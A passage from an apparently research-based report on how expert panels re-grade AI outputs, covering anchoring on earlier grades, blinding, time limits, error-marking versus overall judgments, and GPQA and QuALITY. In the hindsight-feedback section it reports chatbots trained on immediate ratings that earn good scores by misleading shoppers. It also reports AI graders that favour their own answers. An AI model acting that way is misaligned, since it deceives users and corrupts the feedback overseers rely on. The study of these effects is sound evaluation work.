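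These errors were also easy to reject because each attached a random criticism to a random word. Real raters' mistakes tend to have some plausible basis, so a panel would probably accept more of them, though the experiment did not test this.

However, agreement also rose in the second round. The translator who revised their own marks never saw the other two's, and those two never saw that translator's, so copying cannot explain any agreement between them. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how far two people mark the same characters, first-round marks scored 0.31 to 0.35. After both sides had edited, the scores were 0.36 to 0.39. Part of this gain comes from looking twice. In Chinese to English, overlap with another translator's first-round marks rose from 0.306 to 0.321 when people revised their own marks, and a comparable figure for revising a colleague's marks was 0.344. A colleague's marks therefore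 seem to add something beyond a second look, but it is unclear how much, because no group started the second round without existing marks.

Editing earlier marks looks like a good way to compile the fullest possible list of errors, but it is a poor way to count how often the first raters were wrong, because their marks become part of the label used to test them. Even heavy editing does not prove that the reviewers judged independently. In a video-labelling study, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), annotators accepted only 24% of suggested segments unchanged, but they may still have organised their work around the structure of the suggestions.

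### A trial with skin biopsies

Translation has no agreed truth against which to check the editors, but medicine comes closer to having one. Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, recruited 149 dermatopathologists, doctors who diagnose skin disease under a microscope, and gave each one of five sets of 18 biopsies. The cases ranged from harmless moles to invasive melanoma on a five-step scale. At least a year later, the doctors unknowingly received the same slides again, according to UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?*. This time, a randomly chosen subset of the cases came with a genuine diagnosis from another specialist, which was always either more severe or less severe than the doctor's own first reading. For the other cases, the researchers said no earlier diagnosis was available.

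Doctors change their minds over a year without any prompting, so the researchers compared the changes with those in the remaining cases, where doctors saw no earlier opinion. Doctors who saw a more severe diagnosis were 1.52 times as likely to move up the scale (95% interval 1.34 to 1.73), and those who saw a less severe one were 1.38 times as likely to move down (1.19 to 1.59). Earlier opinions also led doctors to change some correct readings. MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known* reports that a more severe opinion made an upgrade 1.96 times as likely when the doctor's first reading had been right, compared with 1.46 times when it had been wrong.

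The trial always showed a contrary opinion, so it does not measure the average effect in ordinary practice, where two doctors often agree. But disagreement is the case that matters for a re-grading panel, because the panel can correct a rater only by disagreeing.

Asking experts to disregard the earlier grade is unlikely to help much. Before the trial, 31% of the doctors said that first diagnoses did not influence them. Their upgrades still rose by a factor of 1.29, compared with 1.64 for the other doctors, and the difference was not statistically significant. More than 60% of participants said they preferred to have the first report when giving a second opinion. Ruifeng Guo, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic, defended that preference to MDedge, saying the report may contain critical information. In re-grading, the laboratory can usually separate such information from the grade. For example,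 it can show an expert a rater's comment that a program fails on an empty list, which is evidence the expert can check, without showing the rater's grade.

### Human, AI or a named model

Knowing who wrote an output can shift a reviewer's grade, even though it doesn't reveal an earlier grade. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) gave 556 people pairs of passages that retold the same anecdote in a given style, one written by Raymond Queneau and the other by GPT-4. Participants chose the passage that better matched the style. They picked GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped. Labelling GPT-4's passages as human work rather than AI work therefore raised their selection rate by 13.7 percentage points. For thirteen AI models doing the same task, the difference was 34.3 points.

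Judgments of literary style are prone to such effects because style has no right answer, and the human label also named a celebrated author. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned notes on whether the author had used AI and whether the author was a junior or a principal engineer. Here the AI note had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, but identical code scored about 0.15 standard deviations lower when attributed to a junior rather than a principal engineer.

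These engineers may have been indifferent to AI because they were familiar with it. Nearly 98% of them used it to write code. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier study at a Chinese technology company in which reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. Nearly all of that penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. The researchers did not check whether each participant had noticed the AI note, which weakens the Microsoft result.

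Results outside programming are just as mixed. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated identical advice a little over a quarter of a standard deviation less reliable when it carried an AI label. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found that labels had no average effect on ratings of very short fiction. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that labels didn't change how accurate 1,601 Americans judged a set of policy messages to be. Inattention is a poor explanation for that result, because 92% of those who saw a label believed it. A laboratory can't tell in advance which of these groups its experts will resemble.

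Tests that vary the name of the model have mostly used AI graders, which matters to laboratories that use AI to re-grade. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that false names shifted AI graders' preferences by up to 50 percentage points, enough to reverse a ranking. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports smaller effects. AI reviewers did not penalise papers for disclosed help with writing or code, but some gave lower ratings when the disclosure named ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as the agent that had done the research.

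If all the outputs come from one model, a prejudice about the source makes the whole panel somewhat stricter or more lenient. It does more harm when the lab compares two models, or one model before and after training, because experts who know which outputs came from which may apply a different standard to each.

### When style gives the source away

Removing the name does not always hide the source, and blinding can work better for one model than for another in the same study. In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) gave eight urologists 60 abstracts, 15 written by people and 45 by three AI models. The researchers removed identifying details and gave all the abstracts the same section headings. The urologists recognised AI writing 49% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing, and hardly ever agreed on which abstracts were suspect. The recognition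 rate was 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 57% for GPT-5.5.

University admissions officers did better than the urologists. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked five officers to rate essays and say how likely each was to be AI-written. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the officers would give the AI essay the higher likelihood about 70% of the time. They gave suspected essays lower marks, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for measured quality and for whether AI had written the essay. This correlation doesn't show that suspicion lowered the marks, since a reader may also suspect AI because an essay is dull.

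That ambiguity makes a common check on blinding harder to interpret. In this check, reviewers guess the source after grading, and accuracy near chance suggests that they did not recognise it. The mental health clinicians in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* guessed at chance level but still gave higher ratings to the answers they believed an expert had written. Either their beliefs raised the ratings, or they assumed that an expert had written the answers they liked. If their beliefs raised the ratings, wrong guesses would add noise to the grades even though the blinding had worked.

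Hiding names does little to stop AI graders from favouring their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank medical answers, and they favoured their own model's answers even when the names were hidden. Revealing the names reduced this preference by only about 8%. The graders may recognise their own style, or they may prefer the habits they learned in training, in which case anonymity won't help.

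Researchers can go further and remove the style itself. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) strips out model-specific formatting where possible, gives the responses labels such as "Answer 1" and "Answer 2", and shuffles them separately for each grader. Standardizing headings and bullet points does little harm to a factual answer, but rewriting the prose is riskier because it can remove the vague hedges or misplaced confidence that the panel was meant to judge.

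### Hiding grades and mixing the pile

Earlier grades are easier to conceal than style, because the laboratory only has to leave them out, as the auditors of MedCalc-Bench did when they recomputed answers blind. When experts have to choose between two existing labels, the laboratory can hide where each came from. *TalkTag* (Venturini, Hennhöfer and colleagues, 2026) did this for software that marks grammatical errors in children's speech. Where the software disagreed with the gold label, a reviewer saw both versions without their origin and judged each one correct, incorrect, ambiguous or unsure. The researchers kept the record of which version was which in a separate file until the review was over.

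Agreement between reviewers can be hard to interpret when they have seen earlier labels. For *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), pairs of native speakers of German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba started from labels and reasoning that the lead annotator had produced on translated text. They changed some of them, and the kappas within pairs were 0.80 to 0.89. Some of that agreement may come from the shared starting point, but the kappas alone cannot show how much. Beck, Eckman and colleagues warn of this inflated agreement in *Bias in the Loop* (2025).

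Their own experiment, in which 2,784 people checked suggested figures from company emissions reports, suggests that people also defer when disagreeing takes more work. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonus pay made no consistent difference. A panel that must write a paragraph to overturn an approval, but only click to confirm one, has the same incentive to defer, so both verdicts should take equal work.

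Hiding the earlier grades does not help if every output in the pile was approved. The laboratory can solve this by shuffling in the random sample of rejected outputs that it needs anyway for its estimates, without announcing the proportions. It can also add control items, some known to be sound and some deliberately flawed, to measure how strict the panel is and how much it misses. METR used human-written patches to measure strictness. The flawed items should resemble the model's ordinary mistakes, such as a correct program with one condition changed, or the reviewers will recognize them as tests.

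A well-controlled re-grading also reveals changes in standards, which blinding cannot prevent. Pathologists at Massachusetts General Hospital re-read moles from 20 years earlier without knowing the first diagnosis, and classed about a third as melanomas. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* treats this as evidence that the definition of melanoma had widened. Without that explanation, the result would look like a high error rate among the first doctors.

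If the panel has to see the earlier grades, controls can measure the pull. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) uses a correction for annotators who accept a proposed label too readily. Let A be the share of proposals they accept and δ the rate at which they accept proposals that they ought to reject. The share that deserved acceptance is then:

B = (A − δ) / (1 − δ)

Suppose a panel confirms 85% of approvals and 20% of the flawed controls that carry a false "approved". B is then 0.65 / 0.80, or 81%, so about 19% of approvals are wrong, rather than the 15% the panel rejected. This estimate is only as accurate as δ, which varied enormously between Google's translators and will be too low if the controls are easier than real mistakes. Showing reviewers no proposed label makes the correction unnecessary, but cost about twice as much in that study. A laboratory could also copy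 the biopsy trial by showing the panel the earlier grades for a random half of the outputs and comparing how often it overturns them in each half.

### Recording a judgement first

A compromise is to show experts the earlier grade only after they have entered their own. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used a language model's labels this way. They still benefited from a second opinion, because the labels sometimes helped them find cases that people had overlooked.

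Reviewers who record a judgement first may then cling to it. Liu and colleagues tested this on 108 researchers with doctorates or in doctoral programmes, who reviewed an invented paper. For one group, an animated chart of the results froze at a frame that made the method look weak. After these reviewers had scored the paper, the experimenters blamed a technical fault, showed them the full animation and let them revise their scores. The revised scores were indistinguishable from those of a group that had seen the full chart from the start. A sample of this size could have missed a modest effect, and a repaired chart is clearer evidence than most arguments about an answer. Still, the result gives no reason to avoid recording a judgement first.

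The opposite danger is better documented. Grant reviewers shifted their scores toward invented ones, so an expert's revised verdict may reflect only the earlier grade. People also remember their first decisions poorly. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online participants chose the better of two AI responses and, on some trials, were then shown the other response as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and many justified a choice they had not made. Experts judging answers in their own field may be harder to fool, but a laboratory should not rely on their memory. It can lock the first verdict before revealing anything, calculate the raters' error rates from that verdict, and store any revision separately with the reason for it.

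## Long, unrestricted review compared with time-limited rating

An expert who commits to a verdict before seeing the earlier grade can still get it wrong if they have too little time. First-round raters often have a time limit, whereas a re-grading panel may spend an hour or more on one output. Wen and colleagues, for example, allowed raters three minutes per question and ten minutes per program.

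A reviewer with three minutes can search a long report for a name or a number, while one with an hour can read the whole report, open the papers it cites and check whether they support its claims. With more time, a programmer can run code on very large or unusual inputs as well as one or two easy ones, and a physicist can redo a derivation without following the model's steps. Returning the next day may also help, because a reviewer who misreads a question tends to keep misreading it in the same sitting. Many of these checks reveal little when half done, so the error detection rate may jump once the time limit allows a complete check, instead of rising steadily with each minute.

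Reviewers do not always use the time they have. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews, some written by AI, of papers from Nature-family journals. One scientist, assessing a criticism of a paper's code, explained that reading code regularly "would consume a substantial amount of time". Another thought an AI reviewer's criticism was correct but had not read all the code. A third checked several criticisms with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, so those verdicts rested partly on another model. A laboratory therefore needs to record what its panel members did as well as how long they had.

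### Time, expertise and tools

A panel usually knows more than the first-round raters, has longer, and works with better tools. If it also catches more errors, any of these could be the reason. Suppose the true shares of errors caught, with the same tools throughout, are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | 3 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary raters | 50% | 75% |
| Experts | 55% | 95% |

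A laboratory that compares ordinary raters given three minutes with experts given 30 minutes sees a gain of about 45 points and may attribute it to expertise. If it then hires experts but keeps the three-minute limit, it gains only five points, whereas giving its ordinary raters 30 minutes would have gained 25.

To measure the effect of time, the laboratory has to draw reviewers from one pool, assign them at random to the short or the long limit, and give everyone the same outputs and tools. To measure the effect of expertise, it has to give specialists and non-specialists the same time limit and tools. To measure the effect of a tool, such as a program that runs code, it should give the tool to a random half of otherwise similar reviewers. In the table, time helps experts more than it helps ordinary raters, and only a design that includes every combination can detect that difference.

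Few studies go that far, but some isolate one factor. In *The PERFORM Study*, doctors training in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 73.2% of questions correctly without a time limit and 49.6% with one. They were answering questions, though, not checking an AI's answers. Patent examiners do review other people's work, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that they searched less, granted more patents and granted weaker ones when a promotion reduced the hours they had for each application. Promoted examiners presumably also had more experience, which should have had the opposite effect.

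Better tools can make reviewers both faster and more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether debt-collection cases meet the requirements for a judgment. Reviewers with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 24% to 34% faster. Review time is therefore a poor measure of thoroughness when reviewers have different tools.

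But access to a language model can reduce the benefit of extra time. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied how long participants had and when they could use a model. Those with enough time were better at evaluating sources, but within that group, people who had the model throughout scored 34.0% on judging trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for people who never had it.

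### QuALITY: the same readers, timed and untimed

In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) used a time limit to build a multiple-choice test that people were meant to be able to answer only by understanding a long text. Twenty-two freelance writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, read stories and articles of up to 6,000 words and wrote ten four-option questions on each. The researchers then gave the questions to a pool of 45 crowd workers who had passed a reading test.

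Five workers answered each question under a time limit. They could study the question and its options for as long as they liked, but then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to choose an answer after the text disappeared. Three to five workers answered without a time limit. They read the whole text and answered all 20 questions that two writers had produced for it, which took about 50 to 60 minutes.

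The reference label was the majority vote of the untimed readers and the question's writer. It differed from the writer's label on about 4% of questions. Pang and colleagues dropped any question that had no majority answer or that most untimed readers considered ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 6,737 of 7,620. They classed a question as hard if most of the time-limited readers got it wrong, and 49.9% of the remaining questions were hard.

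Individual time-limited readers were right 48.2% of the time. To estimate untimed accuracy, the researchers recruited three new readers for each of 367 questions, and the majority answer matched the reference label on 93.5%. Comparing majority answers in both conditions is fairer but hardly changes the gap, because only about half of the questions were answered correctly by most time-limited readers. Bowman and colleagues used this 93.5% as the estimate of expert performance in their sandwiching experiment, although the figure came from crowd workers with enough time to read.

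The speeded score rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because workers found better ways to search. A question that counted as hard early on might therefore have counted as easy later. Researchers who compare models graded in different months could mistake this kind of improvement with practice for a change in the models.

The rule for selecting hard questions also tends to select questions with faulty labels. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference label, and readers working under a time limit fail half of the others. They will also be marked wrong on nearly all of the 30, because the true answer counts as an error. The hard group then contains about 515 questions, nearly 6% of them with wrong labels, and the easy group contains almost none. In the actual check, the new readers disagreed with the reference label on 10.9% of hard questions and 3.0%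 of easy ones. Faulty labels would produce that pattern, but so would readers making more mistakes on difficult questions.

### GPQA: when outsiders have plenty of time

In QuALITY, the answer was always in the text, so a patient reader could find it. Rein and colleagues designed GPQA, a benchmark released in 2023, to contain questions that people could not answer through patience alone. Specialists wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, despite spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access.

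A post on NYU's website by one of GPQA's creators gives a rough budget of 15 minutes for each expert check and 20 for each outsider's. The outsiders, who could earn large bonuses, averaged more than 35 minutes. If the experts' real times were close to the budget, their 31-point lead cannot have come from longer review. The outsiders' extra time and use of a search engine did not make up for their lack of expertise.

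An expert accuracy of 65% could be due to mistakes by the experts or flaws in the questions. In about a quarter of the cases where experts disagreed with the question's writer, they later described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%. The experts evidently wrote these comments after learning the intended answer, so anchoring may have led some of them to give up a sound objection.

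The researchers then selected 198 questions, known as GPQA Diamond, that most outsiders had answered incorrectly. Either both experts had to answer correctly, or one had to be correct and the other clearly mistaken. This was a stricter filter than QuALITY's, but an expert can choose the intended answer to a flawed question. One physics question misused a technical term and contained a wrong coefficient. The first expert accepted the question. The second objected to the wording, but only after the single round of revision. Another physicist said that the intended answer was still recognisable.

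Later checks suggest that few of the Diamond labels are wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, marked 7 of the 198 questions as unreliable after validators disagreed with the writers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for questions on which stronger models agreed on an answer other than the official one, and flagged 6 of 165. No expert reviewed those six, and stronger models could also agree on an answer that is tempting but wrong.

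Even a 3% or 4% rate of faulty labels matters once models score close to 100%. By September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) listed a top score of 95.45%, equivalent to nine misses in 198 questions, and Vals AI had retired the test because scores no longer separated the best models. Seven unreliable labels could account for most of those misses if the labels and misses fell on the same questions.

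### Where extra time stops helping

QuALITY and GPQA measured people answering questions. Checking an AI's work is a different task because the reviewer starts from an answer that may be persuasive. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied this task with and without a time limit. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates, about half of which were highly accurate. In each session, half of the images had a time limit.

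The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of genetic test. In about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right without the AI followed it to a wrong answer. The time limit did not make this more common, but it was associated with wrong answers that were further from the truth and with more reliance on the AI in general. A panel that recorded only "approve" or "reject" would have missed this effect of the time limit.

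Experts can also fail without a strict time limit if the work is long enough. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, had specialists check claims in AI-written research reports on topics in which they had published. Verifying a single claim can take hours, and there were 40 per report. The researchers secretly mixed in control items, with four deliberately false claims for every sound one. The specialists labelled only 60.8% of the controls correctly. This means they mislabelled between 24% and 49% of the false claims, depending on how many of the sound ones they got right.

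The specialists then went through four rounds in which AI systems presented evidence against the existing labels, and accuracy on the controls rose to 90.9%. The researchers had fixed the answers to the controls in advance, so this gain is not an artifact of re-examining only disagreements. But the specialists had both repeated review and help from AI, so the gain does not show what extra time alone would have achieved.

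An experiment with only two time limits cannot locate the point at which accuracy levels off. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula for this from search theory. If V is the time spent checking and κ is the average time needed to find an error, the chance of finding it is:

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

If κ is five minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten, 95% in 15 and 98% in 20. The formula assumes that the reviewer would eventually find every error. If they can recognise only 70% of errors, the curve has the same shape but flattens at 70%. A laboratory that sees no gain between 30 and 60 minutes therefore can't conclude that few errors remain. It needs control items to estimate what share of the errors the reviewer has found.

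The formula also makes raters harder to measure, because a reviewer's false approval rate can rise even when the reviewer is just as capable and the errors are no harder to see. Lijo calculates how long a sensible reviewer would check each output if a missed error took up 600 minutes later and fixing one took ten. The answer is about 18 minutes if 30% of outputs are wrong and about six if 3% are. In both cases, about 0.85% of all outputs are errors that get through, but the false approval rate rises from about 3% to 28% because the reviewer spends less time checking each of the better model's outputs.

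Lijo tested AI reviewers and found a less smooth pattern than the formula describes. The reviewers checked nine figures per brief against company filings. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewers looked up seven fewer figures and missed an error in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate. In all 16 misses, the reviewer had not looked up the line that would have exposed the error. People may behave differently, but where a single lookup can show whether a claim is correct, the number of claims checked matters more than the time spent.

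### Judging after the outcome

Reviewers can sometimes judge advice better after seeing how it turns out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this hindsight feedback. A person who rates advice immediately has to predict whether it will turn out well, and the advice influences that prediction, so a model can earn high ratings by making people too optimistic.

Following real people to see how their decisions turn out would be slow and sometimes harmful, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate the outcomes during training. The simulation can exclude the chatbot's claims, so that the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. Language models also replaced the human raters during training.

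The researchers then tested two shopping chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and one on hindsight ratings, with 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and participants rated the service again.

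| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Participants' immediate ratings barely distinguished the two chatbots. More time to reread the conversation would hardly have helped, because participants didn't have the product list. A reviewer with the list could have immediately caught a false claim about a product's resolution.

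Seeing results can also correct expert judgments. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned research ideas, some from experts and some from a language model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that reviewers who saw only the proposals expected the AI's ideas to be more effective, by 6.00 to 4.83, and that after the experiments the AI's ideas scored 4.13 and the human ones 4.78. The second difference was not statistically significant. The later scores are still opinions, but the reviewers were judging results instead of predicting them.

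An outcome is a better reference than an opinion when it depends mainly on the output's quality and researchers can observe it for both good and bad outputs. The shopping test met the first condition better than the second. People who did not buy received no further information, so the test could not detect when a chatbot wrongly talked someone out of a suitable product. This is another case of partial verification, except that purchases rather than approvals determined which cases were checked. Outcomes also depend on luck, since a patient may recover after bad advice or get worse after good advice. With only a few cases, an expert's judgment of the reasoning may be a more reliable label than the outcome.

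### Fatigue, over-thinking and invisible flaws

Long review tires people. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators who looked for arguments with unstated premises reported that their capacity and the quality of their work dropped markedly after two hours. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), by contrast, people judging pairs of texts had almost identical results early and late in a session. Their task was much lighter, with a quarter of the responses taking less than 10.6 seconds. A panel doing demanding work should probably keep its sessions under two hours and shuffle the outputs, so that tiredness doesn't mainly affect the ratings of one model.

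More thought can also lead a reviewer toward the wrong answer. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake deliberated longer and tended to follow incorrect AI advice more often. The experiment varied the stakes, not the time, so worry about being wrong may explain both the longer deliberation and the reliance on incorrect advice. Recchia and colleagues, studying confirmation bias, let non-experts research an AI's long answers online. Participants became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. This may be because people look for evidence that supports the answer they were given, and usually find some if they search for longer.

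A reviewer may also find the flaw and approve the output anyway. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a study of AI code reviewers, Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches at its high effort setting and named the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have treated the missing behaviour as not required by the task. More time would not settle whether the behaviour was required, but a clearer definition of "wrong" might.

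*For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the reader has to recognise what is absent. If a note leaves out that the patient mentioned chest pain, a doctor who was not at the appointment can't discover this by spending longer on the note. The doctor would have to check the recording or ask the patient.

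## Asking reviewers to find flaws or to judge the whole

A laboratory can ask its re-grading panel to list every error in an output or to judge whether the output is good enough. These are separate questions, which is how the AI code reviewer could name a defect and still accept the patch. Listing errors makes reviewers go through an output piece by piece and leaves a record that somebody else can check. But some reviewers will feel obliged to list something, and the laboratory still has to decide which errors make an output wrong. Asking for an overall judgment produces a verdict directly and lets the reviewer weigh a clumsy sentence against a sound argument. However, a reviewer can give that verdict after a quick skim, and nobody can tell afterwards what they checked.

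Reviewers who list errors will probably object to more outputs. That alone doesn't make them better judges.

### Better detection or a lower threshold

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Suppose each output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, who objects when it passes a threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap because some right outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. An instruction can make the groups easier to tell apart, for example by getting the reviewer to run the program. It can also just lower the threshold, so that the reviewer objects on weaker grounds.

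The sensitivity index measures the distance between the groups:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer objects to, and F is the share of right outputs that the reviewer objects to. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. Take an invented set of 200 wrong and 800 right outputs:

| | Judge the whole | List every flaw |
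|---|---|---|
| Objections to wrong outputs | 100 (50%) | 150 (75%) |
| Objections to right outputs | 40 (5%) | 136 (17%) |
| All objections | 140 | 286 |
| Sensitivity index | 1.64 | 1.63 |

The flaw-listing panel catches 50% more wrong outputs than the other panel because it has a lower threshold for objecting, not because it is better at telling wrong from right. It objects to twice as many outputs, and nearly half of its objections are mistaken. Overall, it judges 814 of the 1,000 outputs correctly, compared with 860 for the other panel. If half of the outputs were wrong, it would judge 790 correctly and the other panel 725. The better threshold depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

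The threshold also affects the first-round raters' score. Suppose they approve 30% of the wrong outputs and 80% of the right ones, and their mistakes are unrelated to the panel's. Of their 700 approvals, 60 (8.6%) are of wrong outputs. The panel that judges the whole would put this share at 8.9%, and the panel that lists flaws would put it at 22%. The measured false approval rate would be 44% with the first panel and 54% with the second. Both are well above the true 30% because the panels also object to right outputs, many of which the raters had correctly approved.

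To distinguish the two effects, a laboratory needs control items that it knows to be sound as well as items with planted flaws, because counting how many planted flaws the panel finds gives H but not F. If the flaw-listing panel had caught 75% of wrong outputs and still objected to only 5% of right ones, the index would have risen to 2.3, which would be a real improvement. Small differences in the index mean little, because the formula assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs.

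### What happens when translators mark errors

Translation researchers have tried both instructions on the same texts. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-graded translations from the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Professional translators marked up to five errors in each segment, a short stretch of text. The researchers then ranked ten versions of the texts, including some human translations, by the weighted number of errors.

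WMT had ranked the translations by overall scores, and its ranking had little in common with the one from translators who marked errors. For Chinese to English, the two rankings were negatively correlated. WMT's crowd workers, who compared each version with a reference translation, had put a professional human translation last of nine, while the translators who marked errors put it second of ten.

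This comparison changes the people as well as the instruction. Freitag and colleagues therefore also collected overall scores, from 0 to 6, from crowd workers and from a separate group of professionals. Some of the resulting ranks for Chinese to English were:

| | Crowd, overall score | Professionals, overall score | Professionals, marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human translation | 2 | 1 | 1 |
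| Second human translation | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP (machine) | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The professionals produced nearly the same ranking with either instruction, so most of the change came from replacing the crowd workers with professionals. Part of the change may be due to the number of ratings, since three professionals scored each segment but only one crowd worker did.

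The instruction seems to matter more for single segments. The rank correlation between the professionals' scores and error marks was only about 0.5, where 1 would mean that both put the segments in the same order. Some of the difference may be ordinary disagreement, because different translators did the two tasks. But a re-grading panel has to label individual outputs, so agreement on the average quality of ten systems is of little help.

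In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had thirteen professional translators both mark errors in English-to-Russian translations and score each segment for accuracy and fluency. The human translation ranked first of eight by average score, narrowly ahead of the best machine, but third by weighted error count, behind two machines. Both rankings came from the same reviewers and the same reading of the texts, so they differ because of how the study turned the reviewers' judgements into a number.

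#### Marking first and scoring second

WMT has since adopted a method that combines the two instructions. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed that annotators first mark each error as major or minor, without naming its type, and then score the segment from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first is meant to make annotators score more carefully. In a test on 13 English-to-German translations, the method ordered 94.9% of pairs the same way as WMT's earlier expert error marking. Rankings from the final scores also matched the expert marking better than rankings calculated from the annotators' error marks.

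One reason may be that a formula can count the same mistake twice. In one example, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb for entering data. That choice also made the auxiliary verb wrong, so the annotator marked two errors. The annotator still gave the translation 70%.

WMT began using this method in 2024. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that professional annotators used it the next year for all but two language pairs, which were evaluated with full error classification. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) calls these two methods the de facto gold standards at WMT. For its next round, WMT (2026) planned to show annotators several translations at once.

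In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) compared showing annotators three English-to-Japanese translations together with showing them one at a time. Seeing three together cut the time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds and the average gap between two annotators' scores from 20 to 17 points. But annotators also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9. The change therefore helps with scoring, but it is less clearly an advantage for a panel that needs a full list of flaws.

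Reviewers given similar instructions may also differ in how readily they mark errors. WMT's annotators marked an average of 0.65 errors per segment in the English-to-Russian texts. Popov and colleagues gave their in-house evaluators nearly the same instructions, with some added examples of major and minor errors, and they marked an average of 3.34. The in-house evaluators also spent about two and a half minutes per segment, compared with 34 seconds for WMT's annotators. They may have been more perceptive, more particular, or both. Telling these explanations apart from the error counts would require translations known to be free of errors.

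### Reviewers who start from a model's criticisms

A language model can draft a list of flaws for the reviewer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to write as many criticisms of short summaries as they could, with no time limit. Some worked alone, while others saw eight criticisms by a model and could adopt, edit or ignore them. People with the model's help found about 50% more flaws. When the writer of a summary had deliberately hidden a flaw, reviewers found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without.

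In terms of signal detection theory, these reviewers may have seen more flaws or may have objected more readily. The test with hidden flaws included only bad summaries, so it doesn't measure how often reviewers object to sound ones. The next best evidence is that the summaries' writers judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. The model's help evidently didn't make the criticisms much less valid. But assisted reviewers wrote more criticisms overall, so these figures imply that unfounded ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

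The largest gain was in finding minor flaws. Assisted reviewers found something to criticise in 78% of model-written summaries, up from 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. A lower threshold for calling something a flaw could explain part of that fall.

#### CriticGPT and invented bugs

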